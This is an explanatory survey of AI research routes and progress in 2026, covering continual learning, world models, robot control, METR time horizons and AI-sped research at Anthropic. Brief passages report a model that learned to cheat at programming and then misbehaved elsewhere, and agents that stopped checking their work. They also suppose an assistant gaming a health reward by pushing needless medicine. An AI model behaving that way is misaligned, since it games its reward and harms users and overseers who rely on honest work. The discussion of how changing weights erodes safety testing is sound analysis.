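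Suppose a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after task A, with F = 10 for the first weight and F = 0.1 for the second. Task B requires only that they add up to 6, so their total must rise by 4. With λ = 1, the penalty, which estimates the harm to task A, is ½ × 10 × 4² = 80 if only the first weight changes and ½ × 0.1 × 4² = 0.8 if only the second does. Ordinary training would ignore F and raise both by 2, a change that would carry a penalty of about 20. Training with the penalty moves the second weight 100 times as far as the first, so the network learns B while keeping nearly all of what it learned for A.

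Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way. The network learned many such tasks in a row with only a modest rise in errors. When they made all the springs equally stiff, the network remembered the first task fairly well but couldn't learn the second properly. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each from 0 for random play to 1 for human level. With ordinary training, the agent's total score never reached 1 out of 10, while the protected agent learned to play several games. The protected agent also had other help, including a separate store of recent experience for each game.

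### Newer ways of changing the weights

The most common method today, low-rank adaptation, avoids the problem by leaving the original weights unchanged. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, explains that the method adds a small set of new weights on top, like a sticky note in a cookbook. The method works for small changes but struggles with larger skills.

Test-time training adjusts some of a model's weights while the model is in use, treating the text it is reading as training data. Some versions undo the changes after each input, so they help with long documents but don't give the model a lasting memory. Titans, a design that Google researchers published around the start of 2025, adds a small neural network that serves as a memory. The system adjusts that network's weights as it reads, making larger changes when the memory's prediction was badly wrong, and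 lets older contents fade.

*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to the whole model, with some blocks of weights updating often and others rarely. The fast blocks can pick up new information while the slow ones preserve lasting information. The paper's test model, Hope, builds on Titans and improved at both continual learning and using long contexts. The paper treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network of limited size has to discard something to make room. If that is right, designers can't eliminate forgetting, though they can choose what a model forgets.

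*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on twenty facts one after another. The models recited a new fact easily but had more trouble using it to answer other questions. Training on varied examples helped more than repeating the same example.

Researchers at Berkeley compared eight methods on one small model in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026). They taught it to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. Rewriting the model's instructions improved its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. With self-distillation, which changes the weights but pulls the model towards its own earlier answers, the model finished at or above its starting score on all three. But when the researchers used self-distillation to teach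 the model facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts best of the methods that alter weights, but failed at predicting share prices, where the feedback was mostly noise.

### Context and weights in the same test

In November 2026, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego ran the most direct comparison, in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of tasks in each of four settings. The model attempted each task 16 times before learning from it, and only those attempts counted, so a higher score had to come from experience with earlier tasks. One version kept its successful attempts in the context window, another updated a small set of added weights by reinforcement learning, and a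 third did both.

| Setting (number of tasks) | No learning | Weights only | Context only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing one code library (22) | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Using file-management apps (21) | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Simulated laboratory (22) | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Correcting queries to one database (44) | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

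Context alone worked much better than weight updates alone. Adding weight updates to context gained only 2.2 points, not much more than the margin of error, but it also raised the average under the three other rules the team tried for choosing which attempts to keep.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that the two methods taught the model different things. With past attempts in its context, the model stopped looking up information it already had, which saved time. It also stopped checking its work, and on the database it increasingly submitted answers without running any test queries. Reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. The database series was the longest, and the only one where weight updates did as well as context. That might mean weight updates matter more as experience builds up, though one series of 44 tasks is weak evidence.

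### Whether notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that an AI can do most jobs without changing its weights if it has a long context window, good summaries and detailed documentation. Another essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, draws an analogy with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. Recent evidence gives this view some support. Context performed better in the Apple comparison, and the improvement at Epoch AI's game came from better notes. This kind of memory also improves whenever the underlying model does, without anyone having to solve catastrophic forgetting.

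The opposing view is that notes can hold facts and instructions but not skill. A learner driver can recite the rules and still stall the car. The history of the models supports this view. Developers got from GPT-4 to Astra by changing weights, and GPT-4 probably could not have done what Astra does even with a library of mathematics in its context window. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. They argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that an agent's picture of the world will always need updating because the world is so much more complex than the agent. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using ideas from their continual backprop algorithm, but that algorithm's best-known results concern a different problem, in which a network trained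 for a long time gradually loses its ability to learn anything new.

An experiment could test the two views against each other, but it would have to run much longer than any so far. Researchers would give copies of one frontier model the same job for a year, long enough to overflow any context window. Some copies would have fixed weights and the best available notes and retrieval, others would also update their weights, and all would have the same computing budget. Newly hired people would do the job alongside them. Each month everyone would get unfamiliar problems from that job, and the researchers would compare each copy's score with that of a fresh copy. If notes are enough, the fixed copies should keep improving about as long as the people do. If lasting skill needs weight changes, the fixed copies should level off while the people and the other copies keep improving. Epoch AI's results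 show a hint of levelling off, since going from 10 playthroughs to 18 made little difference, but Epoch AI dropped the longer runs in September, before the newest models came out.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing it, and the results apply to the weights they tested. If the weights keep changing, the results gradually stop describing the model in use. Learning one small thing can change a model's behaviour widely, as with the Anthropic model that learned to cheat at programming and then misbehaved elsewhere. A comment on *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that nobody knows how much learning it would take to break the assumptions behind current safety work.

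Notes can change an agent's behaviour too, but people can read them, and deleting them restores the system that the developer tested. Removing an added set of weights should also restore that system, but nobody can read those weights to find out what the model learned. A developer could rerun the same safety tests after every update and go back to the previous version if the model failed. With updates every five hours, there would be time for automatic tests but not for much work by outside experts. If every customer's copy learned separately, the developer would have thousands of different models to test.

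## World models, robots and other research routes

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The accompanying report listed things the systems of the time did badly: long-term planning, generalising beyond their training data, continual learning, memory, reasoning about causes, and dealing with the physical world. Researchers who share these doubts are trying other ways to build a general system, by replacing language models or adding to them.

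### Predicting the world without drawing it

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known skeptic of the idea that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He calls it "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). He left Meta in late 2025 and started a company in Paris, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), to build world models. AMI raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

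LeCun's argument starts with the amount of data a child takes in. He estimates in his talks that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. From this data, the child has learned how objects fall, roll and block each other. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive, because most of those bytes are redundant and people born blind grow up with ordinary intelligence.

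A model can learn from video by predicting the next frame, as a language model predicts the next token, but AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) objects that much of what a sensor records is unpredictable. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll one metre left or one metre right. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict that it stays in the middle, because that guess always has a squared error of 1, while guessing one side has an average squared error of 2. In video, averaging possible futures in this way produces a blurred frame. Newer generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future, but they still use computing power to predict details such as the individual leaves on a tree.

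LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a compact description of the next image and never draws the image itself. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a robotics paper, gives the training objective of a current version. Slightly simplified, it is:

L = ‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E)

Here o is the current camera image, a is the robot's action, and o′ is the camera image after the action. The encoder, E, turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The predictor, P, uses the current embedding and the action to predict the next embedding. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next embeddings. With this term alone, the encoder could give every image the same embedding, which would make every prediction correct but useless. The second term, R, prevents this collapse by spreading the embeddings out,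 and λ sets the strength of that effect.

To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal as an embedding and predicts the embedding that each of many action sequences would lead to. It chooses the sequence whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's, carries out the first action, observes the new state and repeats the process.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) notes that it could then move objects in tasks it had not trained on. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of the field, V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable system that generates pixels takes about 4 minutes. Sixteen seconds is still far too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

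Much smaller JEPAs now work too. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, describes one with 15 million parameters that can be trained on a single graphics chip in a few hours. The model plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks, does about as well on a range of simple control tasks, and detects when an object does something physically impossible. Another design, *LeWAM* (2026), trains one network to propose actions directly and check them against its own predictions, which should cut the search time further.

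Predicting embeddings reduces the averaging problem only if the encoder discards whatever can't be predicted. That is fine for the motion of leaves but dangerous when a pedestrian might step either way. A probabilistic JEPA could represent both possibilities, but *From Generation to Simulation* reports that researchers have explored that idea only in theory and on toy problems. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* reported that new preprints from LeCun's circle supported the training objective but showed that current models remain brittle.

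The boldest result came from a study of 29 October, described in Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero say that a small model forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. Even if the result holds up, acting in the world takes more than a good internal picture of it, and no JEPA can do nearly the range of work that a language model can. AMI has also given customers little to judge. Begeek's *World models* (2026) found that even some partners and suppliers of world-model companies did not know exactly what those companies planned to sell.

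Other companies do build models that generate pixels. World Labs, co-founded by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, released a model in September that works with text, images, video and 3D scenes and can produce up to a minute of video. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that performance improves with training compute and that the company expects this to continue, so this route may benefit from scaling much as language models have. Its immediate use in robotics is to turn footage of real places into simulations where robots can practise. The weakness is that a generated video can look realistic even when its physics is wrong.

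### Learning from an agent's own experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton doubt that human data, whether text or video, can take AI far enough. Their 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that an agent imitating people can't get much beyond what people already know. They point out that an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. They want agents that learn from one long stream of experience, act on the world through more than conversation, get rewards based on measured results, and reason in whatever way works best, even if no person reasons that way.

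One of their examples is a fitness assistant. The user states a goal, and the system turns it into a reward based on measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps. Over months, it learns which advice improves those measurements.

This route has already produced impressive results in simulations. Dreamer, an agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, learns a world model from its own play and then practises inside that model. It was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples, a task that takes a long series of steps. Later that year, Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a large population of agents work out a learning rule. The rule outperformed hand-designed rules on the standard set of Atari games and also did well in games that were not used to discover it.

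The leading language models already use much of this idea, since they now train on their own attempts at checkable tasks. They still lack the long stream of experience, which is hard to provide because real experience can't be sped up. A program can play a million games of Go in the time a fitness assistant needs to measure whether one person slept better. Measured rewards can also mislead. An assistant rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate could do so by persuading them to take medicine they don't need. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents reasoning in non-human ways may be harder to interpret, and that people would have fewer chances to step in while an agent pursues a long-term goal.

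### Networks that write programs

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit facts, rules and programs. It is precise and easy to inspect, but it fails when nobody has written down the right rule. Neurosymbolic systems combine it with neural networks, in the hope that each will make up for the other's weaknesses.

An experiment called AlexNot shows how far the symbolic half can get alone. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger ran AlexNot on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. It looks for a short program that turns each example's first grid into its second. A program that lists the colour of every cell makes no mistakes but is very long, so AlexNot favours a shorter one, such as "reflect the grid", whenever it fits. The search is evolutionary. AlexNot keeps many candidate programs and builds new ones from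 the better ones, while hand-written pattern detectors suggest which changes to try.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The top three entries in the 2025 competition did about as well at more than 5,000 times the cost, though their scores are for the private puzzles. AlexNot took under five minutes to run on all 240 hidden puzzles, which left plenty of contest time to also run the previous year's winning neural network. Together they scored 31.53%, better than either alone. A version for scientific data recovered known equations in physics, biology and business from a few noisy measurements.

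These scores are low by December's standard, since the winner of the 2026 competition reached 91.25%. The puzzles also suit the method unusually well, because they use only a few basic ideas and a programmer can write a detector for each, whereas no such short list exists for law or cooking. Case and Danger offer AlexNot as evidence that adding more symbolic reasoning makes systems cheaper and easier to check, but they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

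The strongest neurosymbolic results so far have come from language models that write the symbols themselves, as Claude did in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and GPT-6 Astra did in its shorthand notes. These results support neurosymbolic researchers' claim that explicit symbols help, but they also suggest that a good enough neural network can write most of them.

### Cognitive architectures

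A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind, with separate parts for memory, goals and decisions. Allen Newell, who co-wrote the General Problem Solver, built one called Soar in the 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. Soar runs on if-then rules. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it sets a sub-goal of resolving the difficulty, works out an answer, and stores the result as a new rule so that it can act at once the next time. Soar has therefore had a form of lasting learning for about forty years. However, people have to supply the rules it starts from.

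ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson, is mainly a model of people. It predicts how easily someone will recall a fact from how often and how recently they have used it:

activation = ln(t₁^(−0.5) + t₂^(−0.5) + …)

Each t is the time since one use of the fact. If a person used the fact once, 100 seconds ago, the sum in the brackets is 100^(−0.5), or 0.1. An earlier use, 400 seconds ago, would add 0.05. In ACT-R, recall time is inversely proportional to this sum, so the earlier use would cut recall time by a third. The full theory also includes the effects of context and chance. It has predicted human response times in many experiments and led to successful maths tutoring software, but nobody has turned it into a generally capable machine.

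A language model can now supply the knowledge that these systems lacked. In an experiment that James Kirk, Laird and colleagues published in 2024, a simulated household robot running Soar used a language model to suggest how to do new tasks. Many of the suggestions did not suit the robot's kitchen, so Soar checked each one against what the robot could see and do, and had the model repair the bad ones. The robot completed 77% to 94% of its tasks without help, and all of them when a person could indicate a preference.

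Ben Goertzel's Hyperon is the most ambitious current project of this kind. It keeps facts, goals and programs in one large network of linked symbols, which logical inference, evolutionary search and neural networks can all use. The programs can also rewrite the network, including their own code. Goertzel expects that when one method fails to make progress on a problem, the others will help. This is plausible, but Hyperon's public results so far seem to be mostly software tools and small demonstrations, and there is no well-known test for comparing it with Astra.

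### Copying a brain

To emulate a brain, researchers would slice and scan it, trace every neuron and connection, and run the result as a simulation. They would not need to understand intelligence to do this. In principle, the simulation would retain whatever the original brain had learned.

Brain simulations are still far smaller than a human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. A simple simulation based on the fly map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. Simulating one second of activity took about half a minute.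 The team built the wiring from data on many animals, so the simulation did not copy any individual mouse's cortex.

A wiring map also leaves out the strength of each connection and how it changes with experience. This is a serious gap for a route to AGI, because brains probably learn by changing their connections. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons in 1986, and they still can't reproduce all of its behaviour.

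### Robots

LeCun's argument about the four-year-old implies that a mind needs experience of the physical world. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a related observation in 1988, writing that computers could do adult tasks such as intelligence tests comparatively easily but had great trouble with the perception and movement of a one-year-old. If a language model that has never had a body can operate a robot well, that is evidence against the need for a body.

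Researchers usually start with a language model and train it to control a robot. In 2023, Google researchers further trained an image-processing model on 130,000 robot demonstrations, according to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The resulting model, RT-2, used a camera image and an instruction to output the position and rotation of the robot's gripper. Developers call this type of model a vision-language-action model. The largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second.

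People produce the demonstrations by operating the robot by remote control, often hundreds of times for one task. More demonstrations can make up for missing senses. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of challenges for humanoid robots says he had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got a robot to do both using only cameras.

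Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, its latest model of this type, on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz, it ran a humanoid called Apollo 2, which picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands while a second model kept track of the workflow (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). The robot succeeded 96% of the time. Its maker, Apptronik, said that a few weeks of extra training had produced large gains and that performance fell only slightly on the real line.

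A 96% success rate is a good result in a working factory, but it covers one repetitive job. At that rate, a robot handling 500 brackets in a shift would get about 20 wrong. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, whether it kept pace with the line or how long the trial lasted (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

More surprisingly, general language models have begun to control robots without such specialised training. Williams says that an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and that by its fifth attempt the model had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control test, ahead of models built for the purpose. But it stopped for seconds at a time to think, and it is too large to run on board a robot.

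Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives the most detailed measurements. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

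Success varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart, and every model tested walked to its goal every time. Astra succeeded in all 40 episodes of those four tasks, but in only 21 of 60 episodes of the other six. The models put a total of five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Most of these results fit Moravec's paradox, though Moravec might not have expected walking to be among the easy tasks.

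Results from a test called RoboColiseum showed a similar split. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly once someone told it to hold the handles. So the model could perform the movement but hadn't worked out that it was needed.

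Performance also depends heavily on how the model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. Many future robots may well use a large model to decide what to do and a small, fast one on board to do it.

These results count against the strong claim that a system needs a body before it can reason about space, because Astra learned enough from text, images and software to guide an arm. It may still be true that skilled handling of soft or awkward objects takes a lot of practice with them, and the laundry results fit this weaker claim well. But robots can share practice in a way that people can't, because what one robot learns can go into the next version of every robot's software.

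### The doubts of 2025 after later results

Most respondents to the AAAI survey had good reasons for their answers at the time. But the question was about scaling "current" approaches, which have since changed. Respondents who meant only bigger pretrained models could reasonably argue that much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and better harnesses. Those who meant neural language models in general would find their answers harder to defend.

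Later results have weakened the doubt about generalising beyond training data the most. Astra worked out games it had never seen, and AI systems have proved theorems nobody had proved before. Astra's results also weaken the doubt about causes, but only for small, predictable worlds. Long-term planning has improved a great deal in mathematics and much less in ordinary jobs.

The doubt about the physical world has weakened, mainly because of results from the last four months. Continual learning and memory have changed least, and none of the other routes has yet produced a broadly capable system that does better at them.

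## The pace of progress and forecasts of when AGI arrives

Several of the doubts that AI researchers expressed in March 2025 had weakened by the end of 2026. It is harder to judge how quickly the remaining gaps will close, because nobody has a unit of intelligence to plot against time. Forecasters mostly use the time horizon instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

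### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by paying people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR averages the times of those who succeed, and that average becomes the task's length. A model then makes six attempts at each task. Software and human reviewers look for successes that the model got by cheating, and METR fits a curve to the results. In one common form, it is:

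P = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

P is the chance that the model succeeds, t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, P is 50%. The constant β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The people used for comparison are like freelancers in their first week on a project, since METR's testers know nothing about a task beforehand. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

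### From 30 seconds to 27 hours

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). By then, METR was running out of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced in January took a person 8 hours or more, and METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable.

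In November METR published results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth had been slower before. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

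If the current trend continues, the horizon m months from now will be:

27 hours × 2^(m/3.6)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27 hours. Models would reach that horizon after 2.6 more doublings, which would take roughly nine and a half months, until around September 2027. Reaching a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, would take about 22 months.

Errors in the starting figure affect this calculation much less than a change in the trend would. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, a shift of that size would change the forecast date by only about four months. If the doubling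 time returned to seven months, a month-long horizon would take a year and a half to reach.

### What the trend leaves out

A 50% success rate is a low standard for work. Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra's time horizon in September were about 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. With the same doubling time, the 80% horizon would not reach a month until late 2028. Fitting METR's curve to those two figures gives a slope (β) of about 0.6, which implies 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. The 20-second figure is an extrapolation, since METR doesn't have enough short tasks to test such high reliability, but it suggests how much supervision these models still need.

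The choice of tasks matters too. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for reading the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. METR also warns against this reading, because its tasks are cleaner than real work and models do worse on messy ones. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up since 2024 and found one mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

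Longer tasks are also harder to test and score. To time two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work. A program can seldom score the result of a month of real work. METR's November update, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), therefore included tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score work, but they are clearly much weaker at it than at programming.

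*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection. No measure of AI has steps that are equal in ability, the way each degree on a thermometer is an equal step in temperature. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may be a much smaller or larger achievement than going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. Lewis is right that "exponential" describes the chart and not necessarily the ability behind it. The chart can still help predict when models will complete month-long software tasks, provided nobody treats that date as the arrival of AGI.

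### Better methods and more compute

Models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better ways to use it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They first put 179 models on a single scale using scores from 38 tests. Few models had taken all the same tests, but the tests overlapped enough for a statistical model to estimate how hard each was and how able each model was. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scored 2.65. They then related ability to training compute:

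C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's ability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b represents the quality of the developer's methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by k gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so a developer could reach a given level of ability with about a sixth of the training compute needed a year earlier.

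The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on k, which varied between generations of Meta's models. The plausible range runs from no reduction in the compute needed to a fiftyfold reduction each year. At the central estimate, better methods account for a little over half of the yearly rise of 0.55 in the ability of leading models. The rest would correspond to about 4.5 times more training compute each year.

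Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, puts more weight on methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in ability in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also published comparisons of models that illustrate how much the second stage of training can contribute. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss, so they were about equally good at predicting text. On Anthropic's general index of ability, however, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137.

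Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so these figures don't completely separate methods from compute. Researchers also need chips to discover better methods, because they have to test their ideas on real models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to accelerate even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the search for better methods, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Better models would help find better methods, which would lead to better models, a loop known as recursive self-improvement.

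A loop like this doesn't have to accelerate, because good ideas may get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research at a company whose stock of chips stays the same. When better software doubles efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. The time needed for the next doubling of effort is then:

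next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1 − r)

Here, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of effort requires twice as much work as the one before, but there are 2^r times as many researchers to do it. If r is 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. The time between doublings shrinks if r is greater than 1 and lengthens if r is less than 1.

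Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho calculated in 2024 that r was about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next two would take about 9 and 7 months with the image-recognition value, but about 14 and 16 months with the chess value. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought suggested a value of about 1.2 for AI, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is too wide to show whether the loop would accelerate.

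The calculation also assumes that more AI researchers on the same chips would be proportionally more productive, but they would have to share those chips for their experiments. Writing the code for a six-week training run faster does not shorten the run itself. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how steps other than coding hold research back, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. If coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Better judgement could loosen this limit, since a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, but METR's tests suggest that models are weakest at judgement.

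In a trial with early-2025 models, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. In its February 2026 progress report, METR said it believed newer models were speeding developers up, but it could no longer measure the effect well. Developers were leaving out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR concluded that its new estimate of the speedup was probably too low (METR, 2026).

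### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked at the company from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on tests, staffing and compute. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

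METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the data were analysed. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

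*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of it, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The public case relies heavily on Anthropic's own index, which measures tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump in 2026 with no change in the underlying rate, but that the unreleased internal models make that reading untenable.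 Anthropic has since disclosed three of these internal models, and 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the one from November scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

The finding that Anthropic has sped up seems fairly solid. The claim that AI is the main cause is plausible but rests on judgement. Neither shows that r is above 1, because AI could double the speed of research and then provide no further speedup if the remaining work consists of slow experiments and difficult choices.

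Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of this kind, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. In its public risk report in August, the company described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was only slightly under twofold, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

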